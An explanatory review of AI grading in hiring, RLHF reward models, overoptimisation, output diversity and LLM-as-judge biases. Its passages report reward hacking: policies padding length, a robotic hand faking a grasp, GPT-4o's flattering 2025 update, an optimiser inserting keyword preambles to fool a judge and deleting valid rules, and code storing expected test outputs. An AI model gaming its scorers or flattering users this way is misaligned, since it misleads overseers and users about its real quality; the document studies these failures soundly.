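*Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025; hosted by the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab) covers 697 applications to a Ghanaian non-profit that places graduates as teachers in rural schools. Each applicant wrote six essays. Staff or former fellows graded every application, and so did OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers then randomly chose which grade would count: the human's, the AI's, or that of a human who had seen the AI's.

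The trial cannot test the AI assessment effect, because they did this after people had applied and applicants did not know which grade would count. It does show another way applicants adapt, which is by using language models to write their essays. Using detection software, Awuah and colleagues classified 45 per cent of the essays as the work of a language model, and 60 per cent of applicants had submitted at least one. These essays were 11 per cent longer than the others and 55 per cent less likely to include specific information, such as the applicant's university. Human graders scored them about 10 per cent higher than the others, and GPT-4 about 13 per cent higher. The human graders became more sceptical as they read more of these essays, although their instructions did not include penalising them.

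The machine-written essays formed smaller and tighter clusters than the others in a two-dimensional map of meaning. This is closer to evidence of narrowing than anything in the studies of self-presentation, but such maps can distort the size of clusters. The tool applicants used would also have made the essays similar regardless of who they expected to grade them.

Applicants who scored at least 18 out of 30 could attend a day of interviews, group work and mock teaching. The assessors did not know whether a human or AI grade had admitted each person, so they served as a held-out judge. About 21 per cent of applicants received an offer when the human grade counted and about 38 per cent when the AI grade did. Part of the gap arose because GPT-4 gave higher scores, which admitted many more people to the assessment day. But among roughly the ten highest-ranked applicants under each method, 33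 per cent received offers under human grading and 71 per cent under AI grading. That comparison covers only 63 people across the three methods and counts anyone who missed the assessment day as having no offer.

GPT-4 chose better applicants than human graders did, even though it rewarded machine-written essays more, so a scorer that is open to gaming can still be more useful than the people it replaces. Showing the AI's grade to human graders did not significantly improve hiring, because when they had disagreed with it, they kept a different grade about 80 per cent of the time.

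Avery and colleagues invited 2,535 applicants for technology jobs to record an interview, and randomly told them that either an AI or the hiring team would assess it. Applicants told to expect the AI had a completion rate 3 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Learning that the assessor was an AI did not deter many applicants, which makes self-selection a little less worrying in the Upwork pilot. Transcripts from such a trial could also show whether real applicants talk more analytically, or more alike, when they expect an AI to score them.

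*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a much larger trial by Jabarian and Henkel, which compared AI and human interviewers across 53,660 applications. The AI interviewers led to more job offers, but human recruiters still evaluated the applicants, so the trial does not show how people behave when an AI is assessing them.

### Telling applicants the criteria

Goergen and colleagues advise companies to practise "radical transparency" by disclosing that they use AI and explaining what it evaluates. If the AI rewards creativity and emotional intelligence, candidates should know. Telling them would correct the false belief that it does not, which now hurts applicants who could have shown those qualities, and would help people who cannot pay for inside advice. Kleinberg and Raghavan's objection to secret scoring rules also supports disclosure, since some applicants will find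 out the criteria anyway.

However, applicants can switch from gaming imagined criteria to gaming the real ones. In Study 5b, a short prompt about an algorithm taking intuition into account was enough to reverse the effect, which suggests that this could happen easily. A company that says it values emotional intelligence may simply receive more claims of it.

The Ghanaian non-profit kept its grading criteria from applicants. For an essay on what makes an excellent education, the top grade required specific examples of what the applicant would do. If the non-profit had published this requirement, some applicants would have thought harder about their plans, while others could have pasted it into a language model and asked for examples. Both groups' essays might have earned the same grade.

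*When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) is the closest study that year to a replication of the AI assessment effect, and it suggests that disclosure may not remove the guesswork about what a judge wants. Almog, Lippman and Martin paid 208 people to write captions for 20 images. They told everyone that the captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate, and randomly assigned ChatGPT or a graduate student as the judge. A caption in the top 30 per cent for its image earned a dollar.

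| Average per caption | ChatGPT as judge | Human as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 251 | 229 |
| Time in seconds | 85 | 94 |
| Share with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Grade from ChatGPT, out of 9 | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Grade from humans, out of 9 | 5.07 | 4.97 |

People wrote more for ChatGPT than for human graders, and in less time, even though the stated criteria were identical. An extra 100 characters was associated with about half a point more from ChatGPT and a full point more from the human graders. Anyone who expected length to raise ChatGPT's scores more than human scores was wrong.

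Almog and colleagues conclude that quality fell under the AI judge, because both kinds of grader gave captions written for it lower marks than captions of the same length written for a human. That conclusion is less secure than the differences in the table, since the type of judge also affected caption length. Before the adjustment for length, the human graders slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT. Participants also said that a high score from a human would make them happier, so some may have lacked motivation rather than tried to game the AI judge.

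An employer's announced criteria may also differ from what its software rewards. *AI self preferencing in algorithmic hiring* tested language models as résumé screeners and found that they favoured résumés they had written. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who submitted human-written résumés. An employer that truthfully said it was looking for skills and experience would not have warned applicants about this. If it disclosed which model it used, applicants would have a reason to use the same one, and their résumés would probably become more alike.

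Goergen and colleagues consider adding a human as another remedy. In Study 6, having a human make the final decision reduced the AI assessment effect but did not remove it. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* also cites two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which applicants thought better of an organisation when a manager reviewed the AI's rejections, though that finding does not show that the reviewed decisions were more accurate.

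Employers can most safely disclose what they assess when appearing to have a quality takes nearly as much effort as acquiring it. Anyone can rate themselves 7 for intuition, so the rating becomes almost useless once an employer announces that intuition counts. If an employer instead announces that applicants will have to teach a short lesson, most of the useful preparation is learning to teach.

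## AI systems trained against reward models, 2017 to 2026

An AI system trained against an automated judge receives a score for every answer, whereas job applicants rarely see one. After each batch, the training software adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) had about 192,000 summaries scored while training one system for *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*.

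Training requires more answers than people can mark, so developers train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs using people's choices between pairs of short video clips. Developers then applied the method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to language models. Some now use an LLM judge in place of the reward model.

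### From human choices to a trained policy

Training usually starts with a language model already trained on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers. This model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Kirk and colleagues used about 64,000 such choices between summaries of Reddit posts.

The developers next fit a reward model, which gives each answer a number r. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

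1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 per cent. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

Finally, the developers train the policy, which begins as a copy of the starting model. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software shifts probability towards the ones that scored well. A policy that cared only about reward could drift into text unlike anything the reward model had seen, so developers subtract a penalty and maximise

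average reward − β × KL.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. If π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) is the policy's probability, then KL = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]. It is zero if the two are identical and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the starting model rarely gave. β is the penalty for each unit of divergence.

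This objective has an exact solution, which Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, set out along with an alternative. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

With a very large β, the policy stays where it started. As β approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the answer with the highest reward.

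### Narrowing when the reward is correct

Suppose a model writes in three styles, and the rewards measure their true quality perfectly. The numbers are invented.

| | Style A | Style B | Style C | Average reward | Effective number of styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | | |
| Starting share | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.04 | 2.8 |
| Share with β = 1 | 48% | 35% | 17% | 1.05 | 2.8 |
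| Share with β = 0.1 | 18% | 79% | 3% | 1.16 | 1.8 |

Style B is only slightly better than style A, but the formula multiplies B's odds against A by exp(0.2/β), which is 1.2 when β is 1 and 7.4 when β is 0.1. The third policy is better for a user who asks one question, but it gives a user who asks for ten ideas about eight in the same style.

The reward here is correct and average quality has risen, so this is not metric gaming. The style narrows because training maximises an average, which does not rise when the policy offers a second good style. If raters favour a style that was rare to begin with, moderate training can instead make the mix of styles more even.

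The formula also preserves the starting mix among equally good answers. Training may change that mix because it doesn't always reach the exact solution. Pan and colleagues consider a reward of 1 for any acceptable answer and 0 for any other, with no penalty. A policy that always gives the same acceptable answer then earns the maximum reward, as does a policy that uses all of them.

### When the score rises and quality falls

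Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against a small model and used the gold model as a held-out judge.

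They applied pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the starting model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. In both cases the true reward first rose and then fell, while the small model's score went on rising. With d for the square root of KL, the true reward followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling
- d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning.

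The coefficient a describes the early gain and b the damage that builds up later. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the penalty.) For best-of-n, KL equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the first formula predicts the effect of choosing from more answers. With invented coefficients of a = 1 and b = 0.2:

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
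| 16 | 1.8 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 1.02 |

In best-of-n sampling, most of the benefit comes at small n, and the later decline is slow because KL divergence from the original model grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it held for up to 60,000. Larger reward models led to less over-optimisation at a given distance from the initial policy. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy of 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one of 1.2 billion, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

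If the reward model's errors were only independent, normally distributed noise, selecting on its score would give smaller gains than the score predicted, but true reward would not fall. It did fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal failure, in which the policy produces kinds of answer that were not in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour length keeps rewarding extra words after they stop helping. The researchers had seen trained systems write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

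Gao and colleagues' design leaves out the errors that occur when human raters are fooled, because a gold model's labels are correct by definition. They mention one such case from the early preference experiments, in which a robotic hand learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. They also warn that their curves might not hold for systems that, unlike theirs, can deliberately manipulate the scorer.

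#### What later studies changed

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives r(y) as β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] plus a constant, so any policy implies a set of rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the policy until its implied rewards predict people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for true quality.

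In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) examined the effect of the quantity of preference data, for which the 2022 study had found no clean law. They prove that in a simplified model the achievable gain is roughly proportional to √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Extra optimisation helps only until K reaches about ln M, because beyond that point the comparisons contain too little information to support it.

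Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction that peak true reward grows with √ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √ln M fitted the peak true reward closely (R² = 0.992). A linear fit in M was poor (0.571), but ln M did almost as well as √ln M (0.990), so the evidence for strongly diminishing returns is better than the evidence for the exact curve. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln M by only a quarter. The study re-weighted and selected from existing answers instead of training a policy, and it used no human raters, so the law still needs testing under ordinary conditions.

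### Length and approval

Policies learned to write longer answers because reward models, like essay markers, treat length as a proxy for quality. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that much of the gain in reward during preference training came from longer answers. A reward based on length alone reproduced most of the apparent improvement over the starting model. Some reported gains are therefore doubtful, because the judges who confirmed them may also have favored length.

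Correcting for length does not cure over-optimisation, because the policy can still exploit other proxies. In the 2024 study of direct methods, adding a length correction changed the balance between divergence and quality, but quality still declined and may have declined more. Smaller models, and models allowed less divergence, relied more on simple features such as length.

The best-known case in a released product is OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users found that the updated model flattered them and endorsed poor decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting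 flattery.

Adding a second reward can change which answer training favours. In a hypothetical case, suppose the main reward is 1.0 for a frank answer and 0.7 for a flattering one, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If the total is the main reward plus w times the user rating, the frank answer scores higher as long as w is below 0.75. Above that, training favours the flattering answer, even though its main reward is still lower.

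Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its automated evaluations looked good and the users in a small trial liked the model. The trial could not serve as a held-out judge, as the testers had, because it shared the new reward's flaw of measuring what users liked at the time. OpenAI had changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

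This was metric gaming, since agreeable answers raised approval without helping users more. OpenAI published nothing on whether the answers also became less varied.

### What happens to variety

Kirk and colleagues compared systems at different stages of training, which separates the effect of preference training from that of the examples that came before it. They started from LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts. They measured variety in three ways:

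- Syntactic diversity is the proportion of distinct word sequences, with a correction for length.
- Semantic diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between summaries, which a program calculates from numerical representations of their meaning.
- Logical diversity rises when sentences from different summaries contradict each other, and falls when one implies another.

After RLHF, syntactic and semantic diversity were much lower than after training on examples alone, while logical diversity hardly changed. A comparison of one summary from each post, made to test whether the system wrote the same way about every subject, also showed slightly more uniformity.

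Best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model produced summaries of different posts that were about as varied as those of the model trained on examples, or more varied, on the syntactic and semantic measures. Some of the uniformity seen with reinforcement learning must therefore come from how it optimizes for the reward model's preferences, not from the preferences alone.

These results are for summaries. When Kirk and colleagues applied the measures to systems that follow general instructions, they found no meaningful differences. They suspected that the measures suit short texts better. RLHF also made answers longer, which complicates any comparison.

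#### Preference tuning in a new domain

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, January 2026) repeated the three measurements on newer models. The researchers trained models on human preferences about Reddit summaries and tested them on news articles. They also tried synthetic preferences for the news articles. They had a larger "teacher" model summarise each article, then labelled its summary as better than the original reference summary without asking anyone to compare the two.

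| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Semantic diversity | News summaries preferred to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from Reddit | 0.46 | 36.1% |
| DPO with human preferences from Reddit | 0.24 | 58.1% |
| DPO with synthetic news preferences | 0.07–0.08 | 78.5% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) with synthetic news preferences | 0.25 | 80.2% |

An LLM judge decided which summary was better. From the first row to the third, quality as measured by the judge more than doubled, while semantic diversity fell by over 80 per cent. The last row is the most encouraging, because GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer against others to the same prompt, won slightly more comparisons than DPO with the same synthetic data and kept about three times as much diversity. Here DPO, a direct method, narrowed the output more than reinforcement learning, which had appeared to be the cause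 of narrowing in 2023.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning kept more variety because the policy learns from its own changing answers, while direct methods train repeatedly on a fixed set of pairs. They did not test this explanation separately.

The system trained on synthetic preferences reused one template for summaries on unrelated subjects. These summaries opened with "The article discusses", continued with what the author argued or described, and ended with what the article also recommended. The template appeared in about 10 per cent of the system's summaries and 10.5 per cent of the teacher's, but in only about 0.2 per cent of the human reference summaries. Much of this narrowing therefore came from imitating the teacher, and a different teacher would probably have passed on a different template.

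The LLM judge did not detect it because each summary was fluent when read alone. In a second test, systems trained on questions to engineers still answered cooking questions in an engineer's manner, and the ordinary judge rated the answers helpful. When the researchers instructed a judge to penalise answers that did not suit a cooking forum, the score of the system tuned only on engineering preferences dropped by nearly four points.

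#### Similarity between models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 language models on open-ended requests. Individual models repeated themselves, and models from different companies gave strikingly similar answers, so a user who switches to another company's model for a fresh idea may get the same one. For example, when the models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers called it a river or a weaver.

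The study is evidence of narrowing across the field, but it compared finished products, so it could not separate the effect of preference training from other possible causes. The companies also train on overlapping internet text, give their raters similar instructions, and sometimes train on the output of each other's models.

#### A taste for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to the raters. People tend to prefer familiar text that is easy to process, and they found signs of this in a public set of human ratings. When two answers were equally correct, raters tended to favour the one to which a language model assigned a higher probability.

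The formula for the best policy shows what such a bias would do. Suppose raters add α ln π₀(y) to the true quality of each answer, so that more typical text gets a bonus. The best policy is then proportional to

π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r(y)/β).

Even if all answers are equally good, raising the starting probabilities to a power above 1 makes common answers more common. With α and β both at 0.1, the power is 2. Three equally good styles that start at 50, 30 and 20 per cent end at about 66, 24 and 11 per cent, and the effective number of styles falls from 2.8 to 2.3.

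Unlike in the earlier example, the narrowing here comes from a faulty reward. Training on more choices from the same people would not remove it, because the reward model would be predicting their taste correctly. Zhang and colleagues recovered some variety just by asking a model for several answers with their probabilities, which suggests that training had made the other answers less likely without erasing them.

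### Attempts to keep variety and prevent gaming

#### A stronger penalty

According to the formula, a stronger KL penalty (a larger β) should preserve variety, as it did in the invented example. When Kirk and colleagues tested this, a stronger penalty instead reduced the variety of summaries for each post. It also lowered quality, as they had expected. They offered no explanation for the loss of variety. The formula describes a policy that solves the problem exactly, and a real training run may stop at a quite different policy.

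A KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the initial model, seems to do little against gaming. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty let the policy reach a higher score from the small reward model at a given KL divergence, but true reward did not measurably improve. The penalty acted like stopping training early. The researchers cautioned that the result might depend on their settings.

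Gao and colleagues also considered replacing the reward model during training, using new human choices about the policy's latest answers. If their formula for reinforcement learning held in every round, splitting a distance d into k rounds would add b·d·ln k to the true reward. The calculation, which they did not test, assumes that a and b stay constant from one round to the next.

#### Several reward models

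An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and can use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. If three models give a padded answer 2.0, 1.8 and 0.3, using the lowest score removes most of the benefit of the two high scores. An ensemble doesn't correct a bias toward padding that all three models share.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that ensembles of reward models considerably reduced overoptimization. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced it without eliminating it, because models trained on the same preferences share some errors. Ensembles address gaming, but they are not designed to reward variety.

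#### Entropy as part of the objective

Pan and colleagues instead maximize the variety of answers, measured as entropy, while requiring an average reward at least as high as that of ordinary preference training. The resulting policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to exp(λr(y)), where r(y) is the answer's reward and λ is set so that the policy just meets the reward requirement. The starting model's probabilities no longer appear in the formula, so answers with equal rewards become equally likely.

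How much the entropy method increases variety depends on why variety was low. If three equally good styles start at 90, 5 and 5 per cent, the ordinary formula leaves those shares unchanged, with an effective number of styles of 1.5, while the entropy method raises that number to 3.0. In the first invented example, where the styles differ in quality, applying the method while holding the average reward at 1.16 gives shares of about 14, 81 and 6 per cent, and the effective number rises only from 1.80 to 1.83.

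Pan and colleagues tested the method on four models. Each variety score below is the average of three measures, covering vocabulary, meaning and sentence structure. GPT-4o rated quality out of 10.

| Model | Variety: before, ordinary tuning, entropy method | Quality: before, ordinary tuning, entropy method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.3, 40.4, 42.9 | 6.00, 6.30, 6.54 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.3, 41.8, 43.8 | 5.32, 5.68, 5.82 |
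| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3, 37.0, 38.7 | 7.78, 7.90, 7.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5, 38.0, 39.2 | 7.67, 7.80, 7.84 |

The entropy method gave more variety than ordinary tuning on all four models. Its advantage in quality on the two larger models is too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. Ordinary tuning reduced variety on only three of the four, and by less than 4 per cent. The summarisation studies used different scales, so their larger figures may not mean a greater loss. Much of the loss in these four models may also have happened before the experiment, because they had already been through instruction training.

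A version that kept a KL limit did less well on Llama-3.1-8B, where variety rose slightly above its original level but quality fell below its own, to 7.31. When the researchers used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the policy sometimes exploited the credit for entropy by producing more varied wrong answers, and its reward collapsed. They stabilised training by crediting entropy only when the answers were correct.

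The entropy method made little difference on those problems when the system had one attempt, but its advantage grew with more attempts, particularly on harder problems. Variety helps because correct answers to these problems are easy to recognise, so only one attempt needs to succeed.

### Fewer styles and fewer mistakes

Some of the variety that models lose when trained against a reward model is not worth keeping. A model trained only on internet text can answer a question in many ways, including false, rude and incoherent ones, and a measure that counts every difference includes them all. Suppose such a model writes 20 different answers, of which 5 are usable, and a model also trained against a reward model writes 20 usable answers, of which 8 are distinct. The second model's answers are less varied, but they give users 8 usable options instead of 5.

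Karouzos and colleagues take this view of summaries. Because an article has one set of facts, summaries that contradict each other less are probably more reliable. Training on synthetic preferences reduced logical diversity from between 1.05 and 1.10 to 0.88. The researchers recommend these preferences for news summaries despite the template, but advise against them for creative work. The case for less variety is stronger when someone asks for help with hurting another person, because a wider range of responses isn't needed. In the safety tests, Llama-3.1-8B responded safely to only 33 per cent of prompts about violence and physical harm before training, and to more than 95 per cent after most kinds of training on synthetic preferences.

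Kirk and colleagues also found that, in systems that follow instructions, RLHF outperformed training on examples by the widest margin when the test instructions were least like those in training, which is common when the public uses a chatbot. They suggest that training on examples alone may be better for writing stories or for finding unusual prompts that make another system fail.

Removing errors does not explain all of the lost variety. For example, it cannot explain why summaries of a travel article and a football column both begin with "The article discusses", an opening the human writers almost never used. To find out how much of the loss is harmless, researchers would have to discard the bad answers and then measure variety among the rest. None of the three diversity measures in the summarisation studies does this.

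## Language models and test programs as judges of AI systems, 2023 to 2026

A reward model learns what to reward from thousands of human choices. Developers can avoid collecting those choices by giving a general-purpose language model written instructions for judging, or by using a program that checks whether an answer is right.

### How the two kinds of judge work

A developer sets up an LLM judge by writing a prompt with the task, the answer and usually a rubric, which lists the criteria and what earns each mark. In absolute scoring, the judge gives each answer a number, such as 1 to 5 for how robust its code is. In pairwise judging, it reads two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pairwise judging doesn't require defining what a 4 means, but comparing every pair of 20 systems takes 190 judgments per question, while scoring each system separately takes 20.

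A test program checks much less than a language model judge does. It compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with a stored answer, or runs submitted code on a set of tests. The score is usually 1 or 0, and developers call training on such scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. GRPO compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same question, and makes the above-average answers more likely. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. If all eight are correct, every score equals the average and the correctness reward favours none of them.

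Fluent prose can't raise a test program's score, but the program can miss other faults. A solution with two errors that cancel out gets full marks, and code that should sort any list can pass three tests by storing the three expected outputs. Every correct solution also gets the same score of 1, whether it uses a new method or repeats one for the eighth time.

### Biases of LLM judges

Researchers found biases in LLM judges as soon as the method became popular. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described judges that favoured an answer because of its position in the prompt, because of its length, or because the judge's own model had written it. Position bias is the easiest to correct. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time, a system whose answers always come first appears to win 60 per cent of its comparisons. Putting the answers in random order brings the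 expected figure back to 50 per cent.

Length bias mattered for public leaderboards because a developer could raise a model's rank by training it to write more. In 2024, the AlpacaEval leaderboard added a correction that estimates how much the difference in length affects the verdicts, then recalculates each system's win rate as if both answers were equally long. For example, a system that wins 60 per cent of comparisons might drop to 52 per cent. The correction can wrongly lower the score of a system whose extra words were useful, and it does not remove other biases.

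Newer judges can match people closely on a well-defined task. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model judgements of whether two correct solutions to a mathematics problem used the same approach. Solutions counted as different if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently, or viewed it differently, for example through coordinates instead of classical geometry. Pairs of annotators agreed on 80 per cent of 80 cases, and the researchers settled the rest. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 each matched the resulting labels in 85 per cent of cases.

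GPT-5.2 and Claude had identical totals but made different errors. On the 64 cases where the annotators agreed, GPT-5.2 differed from them twice and Claude about seven times. The percentages therefore imply that on the 16 disputed cases, GPT-5.2 matched the researchers' decision in about 6 and Claude in about 11.

Judges do worse when they have to weigh how serious a fault is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on automated systems for reviewing contracts and code. One judge gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming. A human expert gave it 1, because it never released the memory it used and would eventually crash. The judge also gave a 4 to a program that contained working passwords and silently discarded every error, and it described the error handling as defensive. Wahi chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often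 judges make such mistakes. All the judges came from one model family.

### Raising a score by echoing the judge

Wahi ran a loop in which one language model, the optimiser, rewrote the instructions of another, the agent. The loop kept a change if the agent's score did not fall. In the compliance tests, the agent decided whether a contract clause broke a policy, quoted the offending words and explained its decision. Fixed rules scored the decision and the quotation, and an LLM judge compared the explanation with a human reviewer's.

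The judge weighted certain keywords heavily. The optimiser rewrote the agent's instructions so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those words. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, while the agent's precision in identifying defects did not change.

This was metric gaming, much like the use of memorised templates in English tests. It also gave every explanation the same opening, though Wahi did not measure variety. The exact size of the jump is uncertain. Most test suites had fewer than 20 cases, and the two percentages probably cover different sets of cases, because none of the suite sizes Wahi gives could produce both. Even so, a rise of 57 points is far larger than the one-case difference Wahi usually saw when he repeated a test.

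Scoring errors can mislead an optimiser even when nobody is trying to exploit them. In one case, a software bug reversed some of the human reviewers' labels, so contracts without required tax clauses counted as compliant. The agent had been flagging these contracts correctly, but its answers were now scored as wrong. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the score but made the agent worse at checking contracts.

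#### Six rounds of recalibration

Wahi tried to reduce the bias of the code-quality judge by writing a better rubric, and compared the judge's scores with reference scores for 54 code repositories. The error in the table is the average distance between the judge's scores and the reference scores on the five-point scale.

| Round | Change to the judge's instructions | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
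|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to reduce leniency | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for a second kind of leak | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score instead of after it | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

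Four rounds of rewriting the rubric achieved almost nothing. The sixth round left the rubric alone and changed the order of the output, so that the judge could no longer choose a score and then justify it. Wahi concludes that preventing a judge from doing something works better than asking it to behave differently.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The sixth round matched five more repositories than the fifth, but only three more than the original rubric. Senior engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 repositories. The other 39 were labelled by a language model tuned to come within 0.3 of a point of the engineers' scores on average, so most of the table measures agreement between language models. In an earlier test, the judge matched 12 of the 15 human-scored repositories, or 80 per cent. If those 12 are among the 28 matches in the final round, the judge matched only 16 of the other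 39, or 41 per cent. The judge may have been overfitted to the examples used to tune it, or the model-written labels may be less reliable than the engineers' scores.

### Success in one attempt and in many

For problems with checkable answers, researchers often measure range with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They usually generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate

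pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 16 attempts of which 4 are correct, pass@1 is 25 per cent and pass@2 is 1 − 66/120, or 45 per cent.

Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. For example, a model might start with a 20 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. After training, it might solve six of them 60 per cent of the time and never solve the other four.

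| Attempts per problem | Average success before training | Average success after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 36% |
| 2 | 36% | 50% |
| 4 | 59% | 58% |
| 16 | 97% | 60% |

Training helps people who take the model's first answer, but it leaves worse off those who can check many answers and keep a correct one, such as a mathematician with a program that verifies proofs.

#### The dispute of 2025

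In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that models trained on checkable answers did better in one attempt than the same models without that training, called base models, but that the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. They inferred that the training mainly made models more reliable at what they could already do. Wu and Choi reached a similar conclusion that year. Liu and colleagues disputed it in *ProRL*, arguing that longer training on more varied tasks let models solve some problems that the base model failed on every attempt.

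Part of the disagreement is about what one success in many attempts shows. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem but can narrow the answer to ten equally likely numbers. It has a 97 per cent chance of guessing correctly at least once in 32 independent attempts. A program that checks only the final answer would then count the problem as solved, which overstates the ability of a base model that guesses more widely.

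Lee and colleagues reported separate figures for two kinds of narrowing. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with GRPO and tested its accuracy on olympiad problems. On a separate set of 150 problems, GPT-5.2 sorted the model's correct solutions by approach, and the researchers calculated the expected number of approaches in a random sample of 16 correct solutions. For example, if 60 of 64 correct solutions use one approach and 4 use another, a sample of 16 contains 1.69 approaches on average.

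| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 32 attempts | Approaches in 16 correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 |
| 100 steps | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.79 |
| 200 steps | 31.4% | 63.7% | 1.45 |

The trained model solved more problems than the base model even with 32 attempts, so this experiment does not reproduce the crossover that Yue and colleagues described, although the crossover might appear with more attempts. But the trained model used fewer approaches to problems it could solve. A model can therefore solve more problems while its methods become less varied, and pass@k alone would not measure this loss of variety. Between 100 and 200 training steps, success within 32 attempts dropped slightly, but by no more than the chance variation between runs of the same training.

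### Methods that reward varied solutions

Using varied approaches helps when a system can make several attempts. Lee and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B write 16 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. That answer was correct 45.0 per cent of the time when all 16 solutions followed one approach, and 57.4 per cent of the time when they were divided equally among four.

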